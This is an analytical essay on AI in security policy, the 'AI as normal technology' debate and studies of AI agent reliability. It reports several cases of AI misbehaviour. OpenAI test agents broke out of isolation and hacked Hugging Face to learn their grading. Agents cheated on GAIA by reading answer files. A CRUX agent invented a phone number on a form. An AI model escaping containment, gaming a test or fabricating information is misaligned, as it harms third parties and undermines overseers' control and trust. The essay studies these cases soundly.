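Kenneth Payne of King's College London used no human players in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action at the same time. The action didn't have to match the announcement. The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, which were described to them in words, without numbers. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more extreme one, and only the side that had made the choice knew.

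Both sides engaged in nuclear signaling in 95% of the games, a category that includes alerts and posturing in which nobody uses a weapon. Actual use was also common, with Claude reaching the level of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%.

All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini deliberately chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times the accident rule had escalated a less extreme choice. Some of the paper's footnotes nevertheless describe these strikes as GPT-5.2's own choice. Claude never reached it, though it threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 64% of its games.

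Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behavior. Against the other two models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with a deadline. Its use of tactical nuclear weapons rose from 17% of games to every game. The number of games is small, and Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

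No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, in about 7% of choices. Payne suggests that training may make models unable to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game's design may also be responsible. Every game ended with a winner, so a side that was losing near the deadline risked little by launching a nuclear strike, while a real leader in that position could still lose a country. Unlike Lamparth and colleagues, Payne had no human players in the same scenario to compare with the models, so his results can't show whether people would have conceded more. He also writes that Lamparth and colleagues found language models "significantly more aggressive" than the experts, which overstates their mixed results.

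Neither study can estimate how likely a real war is. Experts in a wargame know that no one will die, and the Stanford sample leaned toward an American perspective. Real leaders can stall, call the other side, or ask their allies, and they answer to voters and generals. A military is also more likely to have a model draft options than to let it command, and the danger then depends on how far officers defer to the draft. The games can reveal specific failures in the models tested, such as GPT-3.5's response to the president's priorities. Later models may not share these failures, so each needs its own test.

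### How a ranking depends on its weights

Belfer's index combines more than 3,375 data points on AI, biotechnology, semiconductors, space and quantum technology. To put different measures on one scale, Rosenbach and colleagues convert each into a number between 0 and 1:

score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

The score is relative to the leader, so a country that doubles its number of supercomputers can still see its score fall if the leader triples its own.

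The scores within each sector are then weighted and added up, and the sector totals are combined in the same way. To set the sector weights, Rosenbach and colleagues rated each sector from 1 to 5 on six criteria, with geopolitical significance counting most. Semiconductors received 5 on every criterion, and quantum technology received 1 on all of them. After rounding, semiconductors made up 35% of the total score, AI 25%, biotechnology 20%, space 15% and quantum technology 5%.

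The choice of weights can change which country ranks higher. In an invented example, Country A scores 20 points more than Country B in semiconductors, B scores 30 points more than A in space, and they tie in the other three sectors. Under Belfer's weights, A gains 7 points from semiconductors (20 × 0.35) and B gains 4.5 from space (30 × 0.15), so A ranks higher. If all five sectors counted equally, at 20% each, A would gain 4 points and B would gain 6, so B would rank higher.

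This could happen to France. The Belfer Center's companion report on the country, *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index 2025* (2025), ranks it 5th in space and 6th in AI but only 12th in semiconductors and biotechnology, which together make up 55% of the total weight. The companion report ranks France 9th overall, while the main report ranks it 8th, probably because the main report's list leaves out Europe as a bloc. Taiwan, a leader in chips, is just above France on that list. Moving weight from semiconductors to space would help France against Taiwan, but whether they would trade places depends on their exact scores. Rosenbach and colleagues provide an online dashboard with sliders that let readers test this.

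The measures inside each sector need the same scrutiny. The AI score has eight parts:

| Part of the AI score | Weight | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Economic resources | 20% | Private funding for AI |
| Human capital | 20% | AI publications |
| Algorithms | 15% | Notable machine-learning models |
| Computing power | 15% | Ranked supercomputers |
| Data | 15% | Internet users and broadband |
| Accuracy of top models | 10% | Win rates in head-to-head comparisons |
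| Global player | 2.5% | Role in AI summits, safety commitments and international initiatives |
| Regulation | 2.5% | AI-related laws passed, 2016–2023 |

Several of these are rough substitutes for what the index is supposed to measure. Rosenbach and colleagues acknowledge that publications miss much of the work in company labs, and that supercomputer rankings are a poor measure of computing power for AI. The United Arab Emirates, for example, controls substantial computing power through the company G42, which conventional measures may not capture. Counting internet users favors populous countries. The regulation score gives equal credit to a law that funds AI research and one that restricts AI products. Where data were missing, the researchers estimated them from figures such as GDP and population, which gives large and wealthy countries an advantage regardless of their technology.

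Rosenbach and colleagues say that the Belfer index is not a conclusive ranking, and comparing it with a rival ranking supports this. Their index puts the United States first in all five sectors. A tracker by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute puts China first in 66 of 74 technologies and the United States first in the other eight, according to the University of Utah's *Global Tech Landscape Shifts in ASPI's 2025 Critical Technology Tracker* (2025). The Australian tracker uses the most-cited 10% of research papers in each field, while the Belfer index also includes money, infrastructure and products. Both rankings could be accurate about what they measure, but neither proves which country is "ahead in technology".

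### Chips and export controls

Supply-chain analysis examines how countries depend on one another, which a ranking can hide. Researchers list the steps in making an advanced chip, such as design, equipment and fabrication, and identify which countries have companies that can do each one. If only a few can, their governments may be able to cut off everyone else. Rosenbach and colleagues find that no country controls the whole chain, and that the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea dominate its most important steps.

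CSET published detailed studies of this kind in early 2021, and in October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Matheny, the center's founding director, had moved to a White House technology post in 2021. The link is plausible by the standard applied to academic influence on the AI Act, because CSET's research pointed toward this policy and people who knew the research were in government. But the dates and Matheny's move don't show that officials took the policy from CSET, and the US government had been restricting sales to China's Huawei since 2019.

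Such studies are better at showing whom a government can cut off than at predicting what happens afterward. Rosenbach and colleagues write that the 2025 releases of DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 showed that the American lead may be more vulnerable than previously assumed. They also describe cloud computing as a gap, because a company that can't buy restricted chips may be able to rent time on them in another country. They write that closing it would require detailed intelligence on cloud operations and substantial penalties for violations.

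### Whether studying the race makes it worse

Critics object that research on national competition encourages the race it describes. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who now chairs the EU's Scientific Panel, argued in 2018 that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if no race exists. Governments that believe they are in a race may skimp on safety and avoid the cooperation that would make everyone safer. Belfer's index gives this objection some support, since Rosenbach and colleagues write of a "race for AI dominance" and advise the US government on how to extend its lead.

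Security scholars can reply that the rivalry is real whether or not they study it. Harvard's rankings did not prompt China's plan or Putin's remark. Restraint also requires knowing what a rival can do, since governments rarely accept limits without some idea of what the other side would be giving up. Belfer began as an arms control program, and Allen and Chan treated preventing catastrophe as a goal alongside keeping the lead.

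The reply is a strong defense of studying competition but a weaker one of this ranking. A country that delayed a model for six months of safety tests would gain no points in Belfer's AI score and might lose some for having fewer notable models. Commitments to safety guidelines count only within a category worth 2.5%. Adjusting the sliders can't correct this, because none of the eight parts measures how safe a country's models are.

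## Princeton's argument that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argue that AI will change the economy over decades, because people and organizations take that long to reorganize around a new technology. They made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They also think a country gains more from using AI well than from building the best model first, whereas Belfer's index ranks countries largely by their chips, papers and notable models.

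Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to include technologies as consequential as electricity and the internet. They describe AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic laws or a scientific breakthrough, and reject the view that it is like a separate species that will set its own course. They present this as the median outcome, not a certainty. The essay leaves out military AI, so it doesn't address the security centers' questions about war.

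The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points about benchmarks and slow adoption, but argues that they use these points to play down AI's impact while denying that they do so.

### Methods, applications and adoption

The first premise is that AI methods, applications and adoption advance at different speeds. Methods are techniques such as large language models, applications are the products that companies build with them, and adoption is people's decision to use those products. Adoption spreads only as firms, habits and laws change, so a sudden advance in methods doesn't produce an equally sudden change in the economy.

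Electricity is the main precedent. Factory owners at first replaced steam power with electric power but left the rest of the building as it was, and they gained little. The gains came after they redesigned factories around the production line, which also required different training and hiring. This process took about 40 years, counting from Edison's first central generating station.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make. The example also slightly weakens their argument, because hospitals were already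 using the tool before outsiders found the fault.

One objection is that software can spread quickly because it needs no new factories. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most of these people used it rarely, that this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, and that a computer cost far more than a chatbot account.

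That is a fair reply to the 2024 figures, but they are now two years old. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) acknowledged that software engineers had taken up coding agents particularly fast. He argued that writing and debugging code was only about a third of their work, and that someone still has to decide what to build and answer for the result. Even in software, he said, the deeper reorganization has not really started. But if rapid use doesn't count until whole organizations have changed, critics will have to wait a long time for evidence that could prove him wrong.

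### Capability, power and self-improving AI

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability, meaning what it can do, from its power to change the world around it. They expect capability to keep growing, but they want to stop it from turning into power. For example, an operator can give an agent access only to the files it needs, monitor it, and install a circuit breaker that shuts it down when it crosses a set limit. People who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, tend to assume that power will follow capability, so they concentrate instead on giving AI the right goals.

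Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also doubt that, at most tasks, AI acting alone will outperform people who use it. They predict, for instance, that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that an experiment in which a chatbot talks people into giving a £20 bonus to charity wouldn't refute the prediction about persuasion, because people often give to charity anyway.

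AI that does AI research is a harder problem for the thesis, because it could remove human researchers as a limit on progress. The 2025 essay allowed that such recursive self-improvement might be possible but expected automation to increase gradually. By July 2026, Narayanan had made the exception explicit, saying that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement.

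Narayanan still wasn't worried. He argued that none of four possible achievements implies any of the others: AI that improves itself, AI that thinks like a human, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. For example, a system that builds its own successor might merely try thousands of small changes and keep the ones that work. Even a brilliant system couldn't quickly cure cancer, because clinical trials often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years.

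This is a good argument against sudden mass unemployment. It is less reassuring about safety, because a system that finds new ways to break into computers can do damage without first going through anything like a clinical trial. The condition also narrows the dispute, since someone who expects self-improving AI in 2028 can accept everything Narayanan says about the years before it. The main question is then whether self-improving AI will arrive, and the history of electricity is little help in answering it because electricity could not be used to automate research on its own successor.

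### The dispute over extinction probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should disregard estimates such as a 10% chance of human extinction from AI, because these rest only on forecasters' judgment. Car insurers can estimate probabilities by counting similar past events, but nothing resembling extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids partly from theory, but no such theory covers technology and politics.

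Judgments differ enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade one another. Few changed their minds. Their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 were:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
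| Skilled forecasters | Near zero | 0.38% | 1% |

A good track record can't show which of them to trust, because standard scoring barely penalizes people who overestimate rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never goes below a floor, ε, of 1%. The second overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, but the two differ on only about 1% of events, and only slightly in their scores. The number of forecasts needed to tell them apart is roughly:

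logarithmic score: 1/ε⁴ = 100 million

Brier score: 1/ε⁶ = 1 trillion

Both scores reward accurate probabilities, but the logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more. The calculation assumes the two people forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, luck would affect both almost equally, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either score. Hardly anyone will make that many, so the conclusion still holds with this much smaller number.

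The pseudonymous blogger titotal shares these doubts in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Titotal notes that a trend based on deaths from AI so far would probably imply a very low risk, but would describe current technology, not the future systems that people fear.

Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, disagrees. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), she argues that probabilities are useful for policy even when the event is unique or rare. They let others check who has been right about AI progress, and they can complement tools such as scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones, such as AI's economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record. They repeated their case against extinction estimates in 2025 but don't appear to have answered Hickman directly.

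Another objection concerned the 2024 essay's further claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. In the comments of AI Snake Oil, as their newsletter was then called, a reader named Aryeh Englander asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Part of an answer appears in a footnote to the essay, which places the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That principle is defensible for governing under uncertainty, but it doesn't support the separate claim that restrictions make extinction more likely.

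### Misuse and the case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor's views on misuse start from *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is phishing. An email that tells an employee to open a link before an urgent deadline may be honest or the start of a theft, depending on the page behind the link, which the model never sees. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write ordinary ones too. The better defenses are therefore outside the model, in email filters and lists of malicious websites.

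*AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, allows exceptions to its argument. It says a model should always refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, whatever the user intends, and it applies the argument less strongly to accidents than to misuse. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that blanket statements don't help anyone decide where to put them. Given the exceptions, the two positions are closer than their titles suggest.

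For misuse in general, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to nonproliferation. Resilience means building society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm. Nonproliferation means trying to limit who can obtain powerful AI, for instance through licenses or a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If those limits are the main defense, one leaked model can defeat it. The limits also concentrate the market, so a flaw in one model affects every product built on it.

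The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI's effect on jobs but not their view of its safety. He argued that AI can develop dangerous abilities that surprise even its makers, and that this justifies extraordinary government action. In a 2026 reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say an intervention is more extraordinary the more it acts on predicted harm, burdens people not directly responsible for it, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They regard export controls on chips as modest and a licensing system for models as far more drastic. They cite the US government's attempts to restrict encryption, which officials feared would help criminals. Courts and later administrations undid those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

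The reply also concedes that a criminal can misuse a new model as soon as it is available, without waiting for companies or agencies to change how they work. Slow diffusion therefore does not protect against misuse, and the argument depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders with the same tools to benefit, because defenders know their own systems and can repair them first. They recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks. These measures would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

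But defenses have to spread through organizations too. If a hospital needs decades to reorganize around AI, it probably won't adopt AI security tools in a few months. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the US government is bad at the coordination resilience requires. They answer that restrictions would gain only a few months, because open-weight models are that close behind the best closed ones. Even a few months may be useful, though, since they also say that tests before release could give defenders time to prepare.

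### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*. They were supposed to work separately in closed environments, and some of their tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. The agents found a way to communicate, divided up the work and reached the internet, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. Hundreds of them then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to find out how the test would grade them.

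The incident challenges several of Narayanan and Kapoor's premises. They wrote in 2025 that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, not development, but these agents did their damage during a developer's internal test. They also expected that agents trained to maximize a single objective would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the open world. OpenAI's agents may not fit that description exactly, but the company described them as "hyper-focused" on solving the test, and they were effective enough to break into another company. The agents also obtained access that nobody had given them, so humans did not fully control the step from capability to power.

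Security specialists see a more ordinary failure. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says that very basic engineering practices could have prevented the escape. If she is right, the case supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to control what an agent can access instead of relying on its goals.

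Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, add that words like "rogue" distract investigators from managers' decisions. One of them, Mihir Kshirsagar, commented on drafts of two of Narayanan and Kapoor's essays, so they aren't entirely independent of the Princeton argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2026 with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They agree that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented this intrusion, but they don't think controlling more capable agents is a solved problem. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do and call for more research on control, usable tools, and standards for how AI companies run themselves. In 2025 they had called deception by AI "a mere engineering problem", though an important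 one. Their reply is more cautious, and they write that new evidence has changed their views on AI safety.

One detail from the aftermath supports their case against restrictions, because limits meant to keep dangerous abilities from attackers also kept them from the victim. Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's leading models to defend itself and had to turn to Chinese ones, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

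A historical comparison also supports resilience. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) likens the incident to the Morris worm, a graduate student's experiment that in 1988 disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. That accident prompted institutions to prepare for deliberate attacks. The commentary also quotes Dean Ball, an OpenAI vice president, who worries that malicious actors will soon deliberately deploy better-equipped swarms of agents. If they do so before hospitals and small businesses have improved their defenses, the Morris worm will be a much less reassuring precedent.

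The intrusion also changes which policies count as extraordinary under Narayanan and Kapoor's three criteria. A law on how AI companies isolate agents during tests would respond to harm that has already happened, and it would burden the companies directly responsible. If a legislature passed it in the usual way, it would meet none of the criteria.

### How much evidence should come before regulation

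In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in itself. They recommend funding research on how attackers actually use AI, requiring companies to report harmful incidents, and protecting whistleblowers and outside researchers. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts disastrously against its developers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question.

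The asteroid comparison makes waiting look safer than it is. Watching an asteroid doesn't bring it closer, but researchers have to build and run more capable agents to learn how they behave, and at OpenAI the test itself caused the harm.

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in Science in 2025, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and colleagues, including Narayanan, argue that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should help produce evidence. They recommend incentives to test models before release, more disclosure of companies' safety practices, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers.

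In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that too high a standard of proof leads regulators to systematically neglect some risks. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. They argue that regulators should first make it easier to find and study risks, and they list 15 goals for doing so.

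The practical recommendations largely overlap. Casper and his co-authors worry more about who benefits from delay, and the Hugging Face case partly supports that concern. Much of what the public knows comes from OpenAI's own disclosures and from two outside research groups' review of events inside the company. The Indian Express reported that in September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behavior. A regulator who waits for evidence may therefore depend on companies to volunteer it. Government inquiries could reduce that dependence, and Nguyen and colleagues list several, including inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and California's attorney general.

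How much evidence a government needs before acting depends on how much harm could occur while it waits for more. Suppose a rule would cost companies $10 million a year, and a study would take one year to show whether a product is dangerous. If a dangerous product would do $40 million of harm in that year, all of which the rule would prevent, acting now is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above 25% (10 ÷ 40). If the possible harm is $10 billion, the threshold falls to 0.1%.

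In the first case, officials can reasonably ask for solid evidence. In the second, they would be acting on a probability too small to distinguish from one in a million, if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about forecasts. Casper and his co-authors could answer that if officials can't estimate the risk, they also have no grounds for assuming it is negligible.

The burden a rule imposes matters as much as the harm it might prevent. A duty to report escaped agents imposes little burden, produces evidence, and can be repealed if it proves useless, so it makes sense even if the danger is probably small. A ban on open-weight models needs a much stronger case because it would take them away from many legitimate users, including defenders. But waiting to restrict these models can also do irreversible harm, because no government can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. The July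 intrusion is strong evidence for rules on how companies contain agents during tests, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to restrict open-weight models.

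## Tests of AI agents for reliability and open-ended work

A city that buys a chatbot to advise small businesses needs to know whether two shop owners who ask the same question will both get the right answer. New York City's chatbot gave businesses illegal advice, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). A regulator deciding whether an airline's AI agent may issue refunds without human approval needs to know how often the agent makes mistakes and how much they cost. The usual evidence is a benchmark score, the average success rate on a fixed set of tasks that a computer can grade.

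An average score can hide the capability–reliability gap, the difference between what an AI system can do at least sometimes and what it does dependably. Arvind Narayanan leads the Princeton team that studies this gap. The team's website, *SAgE*, lists it with the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, so the people who work on AI policy also run the tests.

### Two agents with the same average

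Suppose that two invented agents both average 80% on 100 tasks. Agent A always solves the same 80 tasks and always fails the other 20. Agent B solves each task with probability 0.8, independently on every attempt. If each agent attempts every task five times, the results are very different:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 80% | 99.97% (1 − 0.2⁵) |
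| Tasks solved all five times | 80% | 33% (0.8⁵) |

A buyer who knows which tasks Agent A can do could leave those to A and give the rest to staff. Agent B looks more capable because it can solve almost any task if allowed to retry, but someone would have to check everything it does. In his AI as Normal Technology keynote, Narayanan said that none of the agent benchmarks his team had examined distinguished between these two kinds of agent.

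### How the reliability study worked

Rabanser and colleagues took their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and car safety, where regulators don't accept good average performance as proof that a system is safe. They divided reliability into four dimensions and measured them with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way on repeated runs? | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, costs |
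| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Success after tool failures, changed data formats, rephrased instructions |
| Predictability | Is its stated confidence a useful guide? | Match between confidence and success, ability to separate successes from failures, Brier score |
| Safety | How much harm do its mistakes do? | Frequency and severity of rule violations |

The February 2026 draft covered 14 models. The final version covers 15 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service at an airline. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

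Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then paraphrased the instructions, gave each tool call a 20% chance of failing, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A separate language model checked the transcripts for violations such as refunding the wrong amount.

To measure consistency of outcome, they used a short formula:

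consistency = (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent solved a task. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, a task solved in four of five runs scores 0.36, and one solved in three of five scores 0.04. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. Agent A would score 1, because failing the same task every time also counts as consistent. This is how the least accurate agent in the study, which solved only 17% of tasks, could have the fifth-highest outcome consistency.

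With only five runs, luck makes agents look more consistent than they are. Agent B would average about 0.49 instead of the 0.36 that its true success rate implies, because it would solve some tasks in all five runs by chance. Even an agent whose results were coin flips would average 0.2.

The draft's formula for outcome consistency gave zero to every task on which the five runs disagreed, until four readers pointed out the mistake. *New Paper*, a February post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan announcing the study, gave a range of 30% to 75%. The corrected scores on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* run from 0.55 to 0.87, so the February figures understate the agents' consistency.

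In their audit, the researchers also found that agents could cheat on GAIA by looking up the answers. The correct answers were in a file that the agents could open, and many agents went straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. A buyer could have mistaken this for skill. The final version blocks these routes.

### What the study found

According to Narayanan's keynote, AI agents' accuracy rose sharply over about two years, while their overall reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. Most of the improvement was on τ-bench, where the agent can take only a limited set of actions. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

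Agents usually recovered when a tool failed, but some did noticeably worse when a request was reworded. This matters for public services because citizens don't phrase questions the way test designers do. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which makes it harder for an auditor to check how they reached a result.

The most accurate agent on the tracker solved 80% of tasks, but its confidence ratings barely distinguished its successes from its failures. Given one task it had solved and one it had failed, it was more confident about the solved one 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A manager could not use these ratings to decide which cases a human should review.

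Newer models broke fewer rules. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically in the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and this design explains part of the gap. All 15 agents scored between 0.84 and 0.99 for robustness, so a third of the overall score had little room to rise. Rabanser and colleagues intended their metrics to be independent of accuracy, but they base the predictability score on the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy. An agent that claimed complete certainty about every task and solved 80% of them would score 0.80 for predictability, just below the most accurate agent's 0.81. The individual metrics are therefore better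 evidence than the overall score, and a buyer should ask for them.

### Whether reliability has to lag behind capability

The gap can't persist as accuracy approaches 100%. If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95%, 0.96 at 99% and 1 at 100%.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this but consider it irrelevant in practice, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder ones. In the February post, they estimate that autonomous agents in high-stakes work would need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. An agent that processes 10,000 refunds a day would get 100 wrong every day at 99% accuracy, and one wrong every ten days at 99.999%.

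The gap seems to depend partly on what developers work on. Recent models are much better at matching their confidence to their average success rate, and they violate fewer rules, but their consistency has improved much less. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that companies trained for the first two, though they can't confirm it because the companies keep their training methods secret. If they are right, developers could probably improve consistency too by training for it.

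There is also some evidence that greater capability can make agents less consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. But on the tracker, the four most accurate agents also rank in the top four for overall reliability. Accuracy and reliability therefore tend to rise together, even if reliability rises more slowly.

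These findings don't establish a general law about AI. The study covers two benchmarks and tested each with only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. The February post also includes a straight-line projection of the trend, which would bring agents to complete reliability in three years. The researchers don't believe this projection because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. That expectation is reasonable, but they didn't measure it.

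### Open-world evaluations

Even a very thorough benchmark covers only tasks that someone can specify precisely and grade automatically. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that this can make agents look either better or worse than they are. Developers can inflate scores by training for the test, and an agent may fail for reasons largely unrelated to the skill under test, such as a website's check that its user is human.

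Open-world evaluations give an agent one long task in a realistic setting. People help it past irrelevant obstacles and record each intervention. Experts then read the logs. The CRUX project, which began in April 2026, runs these evaluations regularly. Its members come from Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute, Stanford, Georgetown's CSET and elsewhere.

The first CRUX agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost track of login details it had already received.

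The logs also showed that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for help, which the successful result alone would have hidden. Kapoor and colleagues suggest their instructions may have encouraged this, because they had told the agent they would count avoidable requests for help. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing.

The experiment cost about $1,000, of which $25 went to building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest to checking whether Apple had replied. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, because at that price someone could submit thousands of apps. One success is enough to justify the warning, but it doesn't show how often such an agent would succeed.

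### Two unpublished research questions

CRUX next tested whether agents can do AI research, which bears directly on the dispute over self-improving AI. Existing tests mostly measure whether agents can improve a known metric, such as training speed, but much of real research consists of deciding what to try and what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two human-written papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet published, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. The people grading the agents had already spent months on the same questions.

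A team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute asked how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. Another team, which included a University of Toronto researcher, asked for a way to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and rented computing power for experiments.

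The original authors graded the results on a scale from 1 to 6. The personas paper received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The graders thought the agents had chosen their data and experiments badly and written confusing papers. Before the experiment, twelve of the project's collaborators had given a median probability of 30% that a paper would receive at least a weak acceptance.

But the agents handled the engineering better than the collaborators had expected. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers had to fix only one bug for them. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had predicted that an agent would get stuck in errors it couldn't fix. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results in their papers.

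The agents failed mainly because they gave up on good ideas too early. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly based on small tests. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

An AI reviewer in the setup rejected draft after draft, often for the same reasons as the human graders. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. David Africa, one of the human authors, wrote that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one." Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

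Two failures are too few to estimate a success rate. An agent that could write an acceptable paper on half of all such questions would still fail on both in one experiment out of four (0.5 × 0.5). Kirgis and colleagues also chose the questions instead of drawing them at random. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. No human researcher attempted either question in six days, so it is unknown how a person would have done under the same deadline.

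The cases provide a detailed record of how the agents failed, and other researchers can look for the same failures elsewhere. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent found more realistic data but again ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new. It also mismanaged its budget, but in a different way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. These results make it less likely that the first scaffold caused the failures.

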